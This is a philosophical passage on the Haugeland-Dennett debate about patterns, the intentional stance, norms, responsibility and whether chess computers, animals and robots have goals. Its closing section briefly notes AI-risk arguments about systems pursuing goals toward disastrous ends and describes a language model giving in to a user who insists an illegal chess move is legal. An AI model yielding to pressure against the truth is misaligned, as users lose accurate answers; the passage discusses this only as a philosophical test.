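Haugeland (1998) reprinted the essay in *Having Thought* along with a longer one, "Truth and Rule-Following", which describes two kinds of skill that a person needs. What he calls mundane skills are everyday abilities to recognize things and deal with them, such as telling a rook from a bishop in chess or seeing that one's king is in check. Constitutive skills are abilities to tell whether what one has found accords with the standards.

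Henry Jackman, in *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, gives an example of how they work together. A walker sees an animal in the distance and takes it for a deer, then sees it close up and takes it for a cow. These two findings don't conflict by themselves, because one could say that the walker's word "deer" means "deer or distant cow", which would make the first finding correct. Philosophers who try to explain meaning by what people are disposed to respond to have trouble ruling this out. The findings conflict only for someone who also holds that deer don't turn into cows. A walker who holds this can look again, hear the animal moo, and conclude from several findings that the first was a mistake.

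Haugeland says figuratively that many findings "gang up" on one. The standards rule out most conceivable combinations of findings, so a single bad one is likely to clash with the others, though the majority does not always win. The traveller could find out about the bottle top in this way, and an interpreter could find out about Ella. Someone who dropped the standard at the first sign of trouble would therefore have nothing left to test the findings with.

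### Dennett's replies

Dennett accepts the complaint about elements: "That's a fair cop." He says he should have asked about a pattern's features, which exist only as features of that pattern, and that he never meant to question whether the ultimate elements are real. This settles the first complaint and makes his position clearer, because beliefs now count, like the bars, as features of a pattern. He does not think the slip has the further consequences Haugeland sees in it.

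On the second complaint, he concedes only that he should have explained himself better. He thought the mathematical definition of randomness had already united the two notions. Any pattern someone claims to see in a random sequence is an illusion, while the pattern in a nonrandom sequence could be recognized by some possible observer, even if that observer had to be as large as the whole universe.

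To make this claim more precise, suppose a computer runs every program shorter than 900 bits side by side and waits for one to print a given 900-dot frame. If the frame has a pattern, one eventually will. The search might take longer than the universe has existed, and finding nothing so far wouldn't prove that there is no pattern. But every pattern that passes the compression test would be found by some search. Dennett has therefore removed the tension between the two definitions, at least as Haugeland first stated it.

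The drawback is that recognition no longer contributes anything to the definition. Saying that an ideal observer could recognize a pattern now means only that the data are compressible. Such an observer also isn't the kind of recognizer that interests Haugeland, because it searches only until it finds a program that prints the right dots, and there is no object it could mistake for another.

Dennett sees that he and Haugeland use "recognition" differently. He meant only discrimination and a differential reaction, and he says he should perhaps have used a more modest term, such as "pattern-transduction". This clears up a misunderstanding but doesn't answer Haugeland's question about what makes an ascription correct or incorrect. Dennett answers it elsewhere, with his example of the vending machine in Panama, where what counts as a mistake depends on what the machine's owners use it for. If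 that is the right model for people, what counts as a mistake depends on what the brain's states are for, and a person needs no commitment to standards to make one. Haugeland would have to show that this account leaves something out.

Dennett's remaining argument is that a pattern can consist of elements that its recognizer can't recognize. Haugeland had suggested that if patterns are arrangements of elements, we must recognize them by way of their elements. Dennett points out that the written words "boat" and "coat" differ only in their first letter, yet a reader often makes out the whole word first and only then sees that the blur at the front is a "b". Someone could even learn to recognize "boat" without knowing any letters.

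This is a good reply to that particular inference, but the example also helps Haugeland a little. Oliver Selfridge, an early researcher on machine pattern recognition, printed the words THE CAT with the same shape for the H and the A, and readers hardly notice. The word seems to settle which letter the shape is, as well as helping people read it. The bottle top is an even clearer case, because no inspection of the metal would show that it is a rook. Dennett can say that it is made of atoms, and that atoms are all the elements he needs. Haugeland can accept this, since atoms don't help the traveller find out whether the bottle top is a rook.

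Haugeland also thought Dennett was doing ontology, the study of what exists, whether he liked it or not, and should do it properly. Dennett admits calling his view "mild realism" was a tactical mistake but declines to settle his ontology first. He asks the ontologists to start with smiles, haircuts, holes and voices, and says he will feel obliged to answer once they agree about those. He has never seen a case in which metaphysicians first worked out what exists and scientists then used the result to solve a problem. He compares cognitive science to a boat that its crew must rebuild at sea.

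This is reasonable advice about research, and Dennett grants that muddled ideas about what exists have held cognitive science back. But it doesn't answer Haugeland's complaint. One can leave the status of haircuts open and still ask what would show that a particular person hasn't had one. Haugeland asks the same about beliefs. Dennett usually replies that the predictions would fail, which Haugeland finds insufficient.

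### Inconsistent people and false standards

Jackman thinks Haugeland's account is better than many of its rivals but objects that the standards are too secure. His most direct objection is about rationality. Strictly speaking, chess has no illegal moves, because pushing a piece to a forbidden square is not a move in the game. If rationality is the standard for beliefs in the same way, there can be no irrational sets of beliefs either. But nearly everyone has some inconsistent beliefs, and people often criticize each other for it.

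Haugeland does write that "we insist upon rationality" and that we give up an ascription if we can't explain away an apparent breach. In "Truth and Rule-Following" he says of chess that breaches are conceivable but not possible. As Jackman says, this doesn't help much with beliefs, because inconsistent beliefs are common as well as conceivable.

Haugeland's texts support a better reply. In a 1992 discussion of Davidson, he put the standard differently, saying that a state must be rationally related to other mental states to "join the mental club". The whole set doesn't have to be consistent. Suppose a man believes that a meeting is on Tuesday because his colleague told him so, but also believes it is on Wednesday because he wrote that in his diary, and keeps Wednesday lunchtime free for it. He has good reasons for each belief, acts sensibly on each, and would drop one as soon as he noticed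 the clash. Haugeland also says that standards rule out "the bulk of" conceivable combinations, and a standard can do that while allowing a few contradictions.

The reply works, but it makes rationality unlike a rule of chess. A chess move is either legal or not, whereas people can be more or less reasonable. A standard of rationality that allows some inconsistency will also settle fewer disputes between interpreters such as Brown and Jones.

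Jackman's other objection is that constitutive standards of every kind, unlike everyday findings, seem unable to be wrong. He compares them with the axioms of geometry. The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought that these axioms define what points and lines are, and so can't be false of them. Haugeland writes that "to modify or repair the constitutive skills is to change the game itself." Jackman asks what we would say if all the cats we had ever met turned out to be robots. On Haugeland's view, we would have to say that there had never been any cats. Jackman thinks we would say that cats are not animals, and that we had been wrong about them.

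Haugeland answers this with what he calls the excluded zone. Every set of standards must rule out some things that people can still conceive of and would recognize if they occurred. One example is a rook that regularly moves diagonally without either player objecting. Such things may never happen, but observation can show whether they do. Objects can therefore discredit a whole domain by "not cooperating", even though they would then no longer count as objects of that kind. On this account, finding standards that objects actually meet is an achievement.

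This shows that standards can fail, but Jackman wants to be able to say that they were false. He argues that someone trying to find out what game the world is playing should be able to get its rules wrong without changing the game. The case of Mercury supports his argument. When astronomers gave up Newton's theory, they said that they had been wrong about how the planet moved, not that Newtonian Mercury had vanished and a new planet had taken its place. Haugeland preferred to follow Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who wrote that scientists with rival theories work in different worlds. Jackman replies that this would leave the supporters of a theory that fails in the end with no world to work in.

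The objection is weaker for beliefs. Psychologists have found that people reason about probability much worse than many theorists had assumed, and nobody concluded that those people had no beliefs. But if someone announced that beliefs have nothing to do with evidence, other beliefs or what people do, it would be hard to see why this was a discovery about beliefs. So Jackman is right that detailed assumptions about rationality can turn out to be false, but the general requirement that beliefs make some sense together works more as Haugeland thought.

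### Stances as things people do with their bodies

Haugeland describes a stance mainly in terms of commitment. In the 2018 essay "Embodied Stances", the philosopher Quill Kukla treats Dennett's stances as ways of coping with things using the whole body. Someone who treats another person as an agent may step aside for them in a doorway or glance where they are looking, without first working out what they believe. Kukla also denies that there is a "meta-stance", a position above the others from which philosophers could explain the stances or say which one people ought to take.

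Rouse (2020), in *Stance and Being*, discusses Kukla's account and Haugeland's earlier attempt to connect Dennett with Heidegger. Rouse agrees that there is no meta-stance, but argues that an embodied stance is more complicated than a flexible repertoire of bodily positions, and that people can still compare and assess different stances. Haugeland needs something like this last claim, because his practitioners have to notice when a stance has failed, and they can't do so from a neutral position if none exists. Often they may not need a neutral position. For example, a shopper who asks a mannequin for a larger size and gets no answer will soon stop treating it as a shop assistant.

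## Asking whether the goals are the system's own: chess computers, animals and robots

The shopper can be wrong about the mannequin because the shopper expects certain things of a shop assistant, though the mannequin itself expects nothing. An ascription can therefore be objective, in that something could show it to be wrong, and still leave open whether anything matters to the system. For example, a gardener can be right or wrong that a plant needs water, even though the plant has no beliefs about water. Haugeland doubted that chess computers and animals could themselves be right or wrong about anything, even when ascribing beliefs and goals to them helps people predict what they will do.

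### A chess computer that wants to win

Suppose a chess computer's opponent leaves a rook undefended as a trap. If the computer takes it, the opponent can force checkmate in three moves. Someone who thinks the computer wants to win and can see three moves ahead will predict that it leaves the rook alone, while someone who thinks it only wants to capture as many pieces as possible will predict that it takes the rook. If the computer declines this rook and others like it, the claim that it wants to win has passed a test it could have failed. Dennett requires nothing more, and he would say the same of the chess machine in the Game of Life.

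Haugeland and Bo Dahlbom, the editor of the 1993 volume, thought chess computers lacked something. As Dennett reports their complaint, a person at a chessboard can cheat, tip over the table, lose on purpose to cheer up an old friend, or give up the game and go waterskiing. The chess computers of the time could do none of this because they dealt only with positions and moves. Dennett accepted that this made the computers' intentionality "seriously attenuated" but asked whether that was really so important.

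Some of these examples matter more than others. Tipping over the table only takes an arm, which an engineer could supply. Losing to cheer up a friend takes a second goal that can outweigh winning. A chess program on its beginner setting loses often, but it does so because its owner chose that setting, not to cheer anyone up. Cheating is harder still, because a cheat knows the rule, is bound by it, and usually tries to hide the breach. If a fault made the program move its king two squares, we would call it broken. The waterskier cared about winning only as long as the game mattered. The computer can't lose interest in chess, so it is hard to say in what sense it was ever interested.

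### From community to commitment

Haugeland gave a social explanation in 1993. As Dennett reads "Pattern and Being", norms exist because members of a community enforce them on one another with rewards and punishments that everyone recognizes. Chess players object to illegal moves and expect others to object if they make one. Animals and computers have no such practices, and Dennett takes Haugeland to conclude that nothing exists "for" them. On this view, it is a mistake to speak of the world of the bat, even though a bat flies among trees and insects.

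Kathleen Akins, who wrote about bats in the same volume, had similar doubts for different reasons. She asked whether a bat has any use for the concept of a particular object, which would involve tracking a thing and identifying it again later. Dennett points out that people don't do this with everything either. He could track one grain of sand in his shoe, but he doesn't track the grains on a beach. A bat might treat insects as we treat sand on a beach. Its sonar could guide its wings without any part of its brain representing the flight as a whole, much as workers at Oak Ridge enriched uranium during the Second World War without knowing it.

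Biologists could investigate whether bats keep track of particular objects. But even if a bat could recognize an old rival, it would fail Haugeland's condition, because no community of bats would correct it when it picked out the wrong bat.

Haugeland later explained why a community's agreement can't be enough for objectivity, in an argument Jackman quotes in *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*. Greetings and dance steps are whatever a community takes them to be, so if everyone in a town starts bowing instead of shaking hands, nobody has made a mistake. But the whole town could be wrong about whether its well is clean. Haugeland saw "a fatal flaw" in any account of objectivity that can't explain how everyone could be consistently wrong about something.

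The later essays in *Having Thought*, including "Understanding: Dennett and Searle" and "Truth and Rule-Following", therefore define the condition in terms of commitment and responsibility. This was partly a change of emphasis, since "Pattern and Being" had already described adopting a stance as taking a stand. A community can teach someone chess and complain about illegal moves, but the player still has to care whether the pieces are where the rules allow them to be.

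Haugeland explained this view to Costas Pagondiotis in a 2006 interview, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*. He calls intentionality original if a system has it by itself, unlike ink on a page, which gets its meaning from the people who use it. Like recognition, original intentionality requires being able to be wrong. Haugeland argues that this takes two kinds of responsibility. In science, his example, the ordinary kind is caring whether theory and observation agree, which he calls "giving a damn". The deeper kind is being ready to give up a whole theory that keeps failing, as astronomers did over Mercury's orbit.

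A chess player shows ordinary responsibility by putting a bishop back on its square after knocking it with a sleeve. The inventor of a board game shows the deeper kind by scrapping the game when its rules turn out to contradict each other. Haugeland requires the deeper kind only "at least sometimes and in some people", so most chess players may never need to show it.

Haugeland thought computers were incapable of such responsibility because they must execute whichever program has the highest priority, while people can choose whether to follow a rule they are given. In his view, taking responsibility means deciding who one is, so he calls it "absurd, and even vile" to say that a person who refuses an order out of conscience is just following a higher-priority rule.

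This expresses a strong conviction but isn't much of an argument. It is also hard to reconcile with what he says in the same interview about John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagined following English instructions for answering questions in Chinese, a language he doesn't understand, and concluded that running a program never amounts to understanding. Haugeland objects that Searle plays only the processor, and that people had hoped the whole system would understand Chinese but had never expected the processor to. By the same reasoning, a processor that can't refuse an instruction might be part of a system that can refuse an order. Haugeland needs a reason why no such system could take responsibility, and he doesn't give one in the interview.

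### Biological norms and human opinions

Dennett replied to the social version of the argument in 1993 by asking how a community could establish norms unless its members could already get things right or wrong. He argued that only creatures that were "error-shunners or truth-trackers", whether or not they knew it, could go on to criticize one another.

For these earlier norms he relies on the philosopher Ruth Millikan. On her account, a state inside an animal represents whatever feature of the environment the state has to match for the rest of the animal to use it successfully. A signal from a frog's eye makes the frog flick out its tongue at a passing fly. If the same signal makes it snap at a pellet, the frog gets nothing to eat. The signal has failed by a standard that comes from natural selection and doesn't depend on other frogs objecting to the mistake.

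Marc Slors (2015), in *Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory*, doubts that this amounts to being right or wrong. He follows Daniel Hutto and Glenda Satne, who hold that the frog is directed at the fly but doesn't represent it as food, since it has no concepts for telling food from other things. They call this directedness "ur-intentionality" and think that only culture can turn it into beliefs with definite content. Slors suggests that culture works by the same basic mechanism as natural selection. Natural selection has shaped frogs to respond to flies, and people shape one another to respond to words, tools and rules of conduct.

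Dennett's own views leave room for this doubt, since he disagrees with Millikan about whether evolutionary history always determines exactly what a state is for. Biology may therefore explain why the frog's strike failed without settling whether the frog took the pellet for a fly, for food or for a small dark moving thing. Haugeland's porch light had a similar problem, though the frog, unlike the light, needs to eat. Dennett is probably right that biological norms came first, but it doesn't follow that they are enough. Haugeland could agree that chess players descend from animals that avoided errors and still say that those animals didn't understand what an error was.

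Dennett thought he had already made room for what is special about people by distinguishing beliefs from opinions, a distinction he regretted neglecting. Beliefs are the informational states that let us predict both "bats and bartenders" from the intentional stance. Opinions are sentences that a person has, in effect, bet are true. Polar bears can deal with snow, but they can't think that snow is white in the way people do. People can also suddenly abandon what they have accepted, as the philosopher Anthony Kenny did when he left the priesthood. Other animals seldom learn even a simple fact from a single experience.

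Dennett considers opinions a kind of meme, Richard Dawkins's word for an idea that spreads from person to person. People trade, attack and revise opinions. They also judge the standards by which they judge opinions, then judge those judgments. Dennett thinks this potentially endless process distinguishes human psychology from that of all other animals.

This brings Dennett fairly close to Haugeland, since someone who bets on a sentence accepts that it could turn out false. He also agrees that chess computers are not responsible for what they do. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, about the fictional computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, he writes that moral responsibility requires beliefs about one's own beliefs and desires about one's own desires. He saw little sign of these in Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. But he thinks a machine without them can still have simpler beliefs and goals, whereas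 Haugeland thinks that without responsibility, any meaning its states have comes from the people who use it.

### The firewood robot

Dennett says he used chess computers as his main example because they already existed, so nobody could dismiss them as science fiction. He asks what would have changed if he had chosen robots that gather firewood. They would deal with solid logs, and they wouldn't need to know about human institutions, at least until they took wood from a neighbour's land. As far as he can see, the intentional stance would work for them just as it does for chess computers.

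The robot example does address the complaint about surroundings. The robot might meet a locked gate or a fallen tree, and its designers could give it other goals, such as recharging its battery, for which it would sometimes abandon the search. The example also avoids a peculiarity of chess, because winning depends on rules that people have made and whether a dry log burns does not.

But the example doesn't answer the point about norms. Suppose the robot brings back a plastic fence post. That is a mistake if its owner wants a fire, but a success if its owner is mending a fence. The vending machine in Panama raises the same problem. The robot would show no sign of treating the post as a failure unless someone had designed it to.

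Engineers could have the robot test whether the things it finds burn and change its search when they don't. It would then correct some mistakes without its owner's help. Haugeland could still object that the robot doesn't care about fire and that its designers chose the test. Dennett would answer that people didn't choose their basic concerns either, since natural selection gave them those concerns, and that the robot differs from people only in degree. He may be right, but his answer relies on his claim that biological norms are enough, and the robot example adds no support for that claim.

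The philosopher Josefa Toribio revises Haugeland's criticisms by distinguishing three kinds of failure. In a malfunction, the system doesn't work properly. In "mindless misrepresentation", it works properly but gets something wrong, and can't be held responsible. In "cognitive error", it can be held responsible. The robot malfunctions if one of its wheels falls off, and mindlessly misrepresents something when it brings back the fence post. A person who brings back the post because they couldn't be bothered to look makes a cognitive error. On this view the robot can be wrong about firewood, as Dennett wants, without being answerable for its mistake in Haugeland's sense.

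Dennett was "not yet persuaded" that simpler creatures have no world of objects, even in a reduced sense. But he granted that Akins, Haugeland and Dahlbom had raised a serious issue, and wrote that he had "scarcely begun to answer the challenges they raise".

### Can animals adopt the stance?

If adopting a stance takes the kind of commitment Haugeland describes, animals presumably can't do it. Dennett thought that many mammals and some birds could. In a 2006 passage that Slors quotes, he says many animals can distinguish another animal's movements from the rustling of leaves. He calls it a "further good trick" to anticipate what the other animal will do by asking, in effect, whether it has seen them yet and whether it wants to eat them.

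Slors argues that Dennett's account of the intentional stance is circular. Dennett says that we can discern beliefs only by taking the stance. If so, we can't explain taking the stance as treating something as having beliefs, because we would already need the stance to understand that explanation. It also isn't enough to call the stance a way of predicting behaviour, since the physical and design stances are too.

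Slors would instead describe what people do when they talk about beliefs and desires, including the social rules they follow and when they use the words. He thinks Dennett can't give this answer, because animals don't take part in these practices and because Dennett also lets people adopt the stance towards things outside the practices, such as thermostats. Slors concludes that only humans can adopt the intentional stance.

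The thermostat poses little difficulty, since people can learn a word among themselves and then apply it to something that doesn't speak. Animals are a harder case, but Dennett could describe what they do in other terms. Suppose a crow moves its hidden food only if another crow saw it hide the food. A biologist could report that the crow responds to what others have been in a position to see, without using the word "belief". If the crow also adjusted its behaviour to how hungry the other crow was and whether that crow could reach the food, it would be doing something like what Dennett's forecaster does with the mouse.

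Slors might reply that this is only a set of habits, and that we can't call the crow's expectations rational without appealing to beliefs again. Dennett should describe more fully what the stance involves, but the circularity argument doesn't show that he can't.

### Current AI systems

Researchers who worry about dangerous AI have asked whether such systems would be agents with goals. In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous jbkjr (2021) proposed asking instead how far it makes sense to treat a particular system as an agent, given what the observer knows. The essay applies the same idea to people, and attributes their beliefs and desires to parts of the mind taking the intentional stance towards other parts. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, mostly agreed but commented that this can't support arguments about AI risk, which depend on predicting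 that a system will do something new and disastrous. The stance has been tested only in situations people have already observed, so one needs other evidence, such as how the system works inside, to expect the same goals to guide it elsewhere. jbkjr replied that one could also require the ascribed goals to predict behaviour in new situations, but accepted that this takes further assumptions about the system.

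The complaint about truncated surroundings has much less force against today's language models than against the chess computers of 1993. A user can ask a model to let a child win at chess, and it can suggest a different game or decline to play. It can also state and revise opinions, which no bat can do, though it is less clear that it has anything at stake when they turn out false. One could test a model by Haugeland's standards by insisting that an illegal move is legal. If the model gives in whenever the user presses it, it isn't holding the game to its rules, however well it recites them. If it stands firm, and notices and corrects its own illegal moves, it does much of what Haugeland expects of an ordinary player. He might say that it behaves this way only because its developers trained it to, but children also learn from other people to object to illegal moves.
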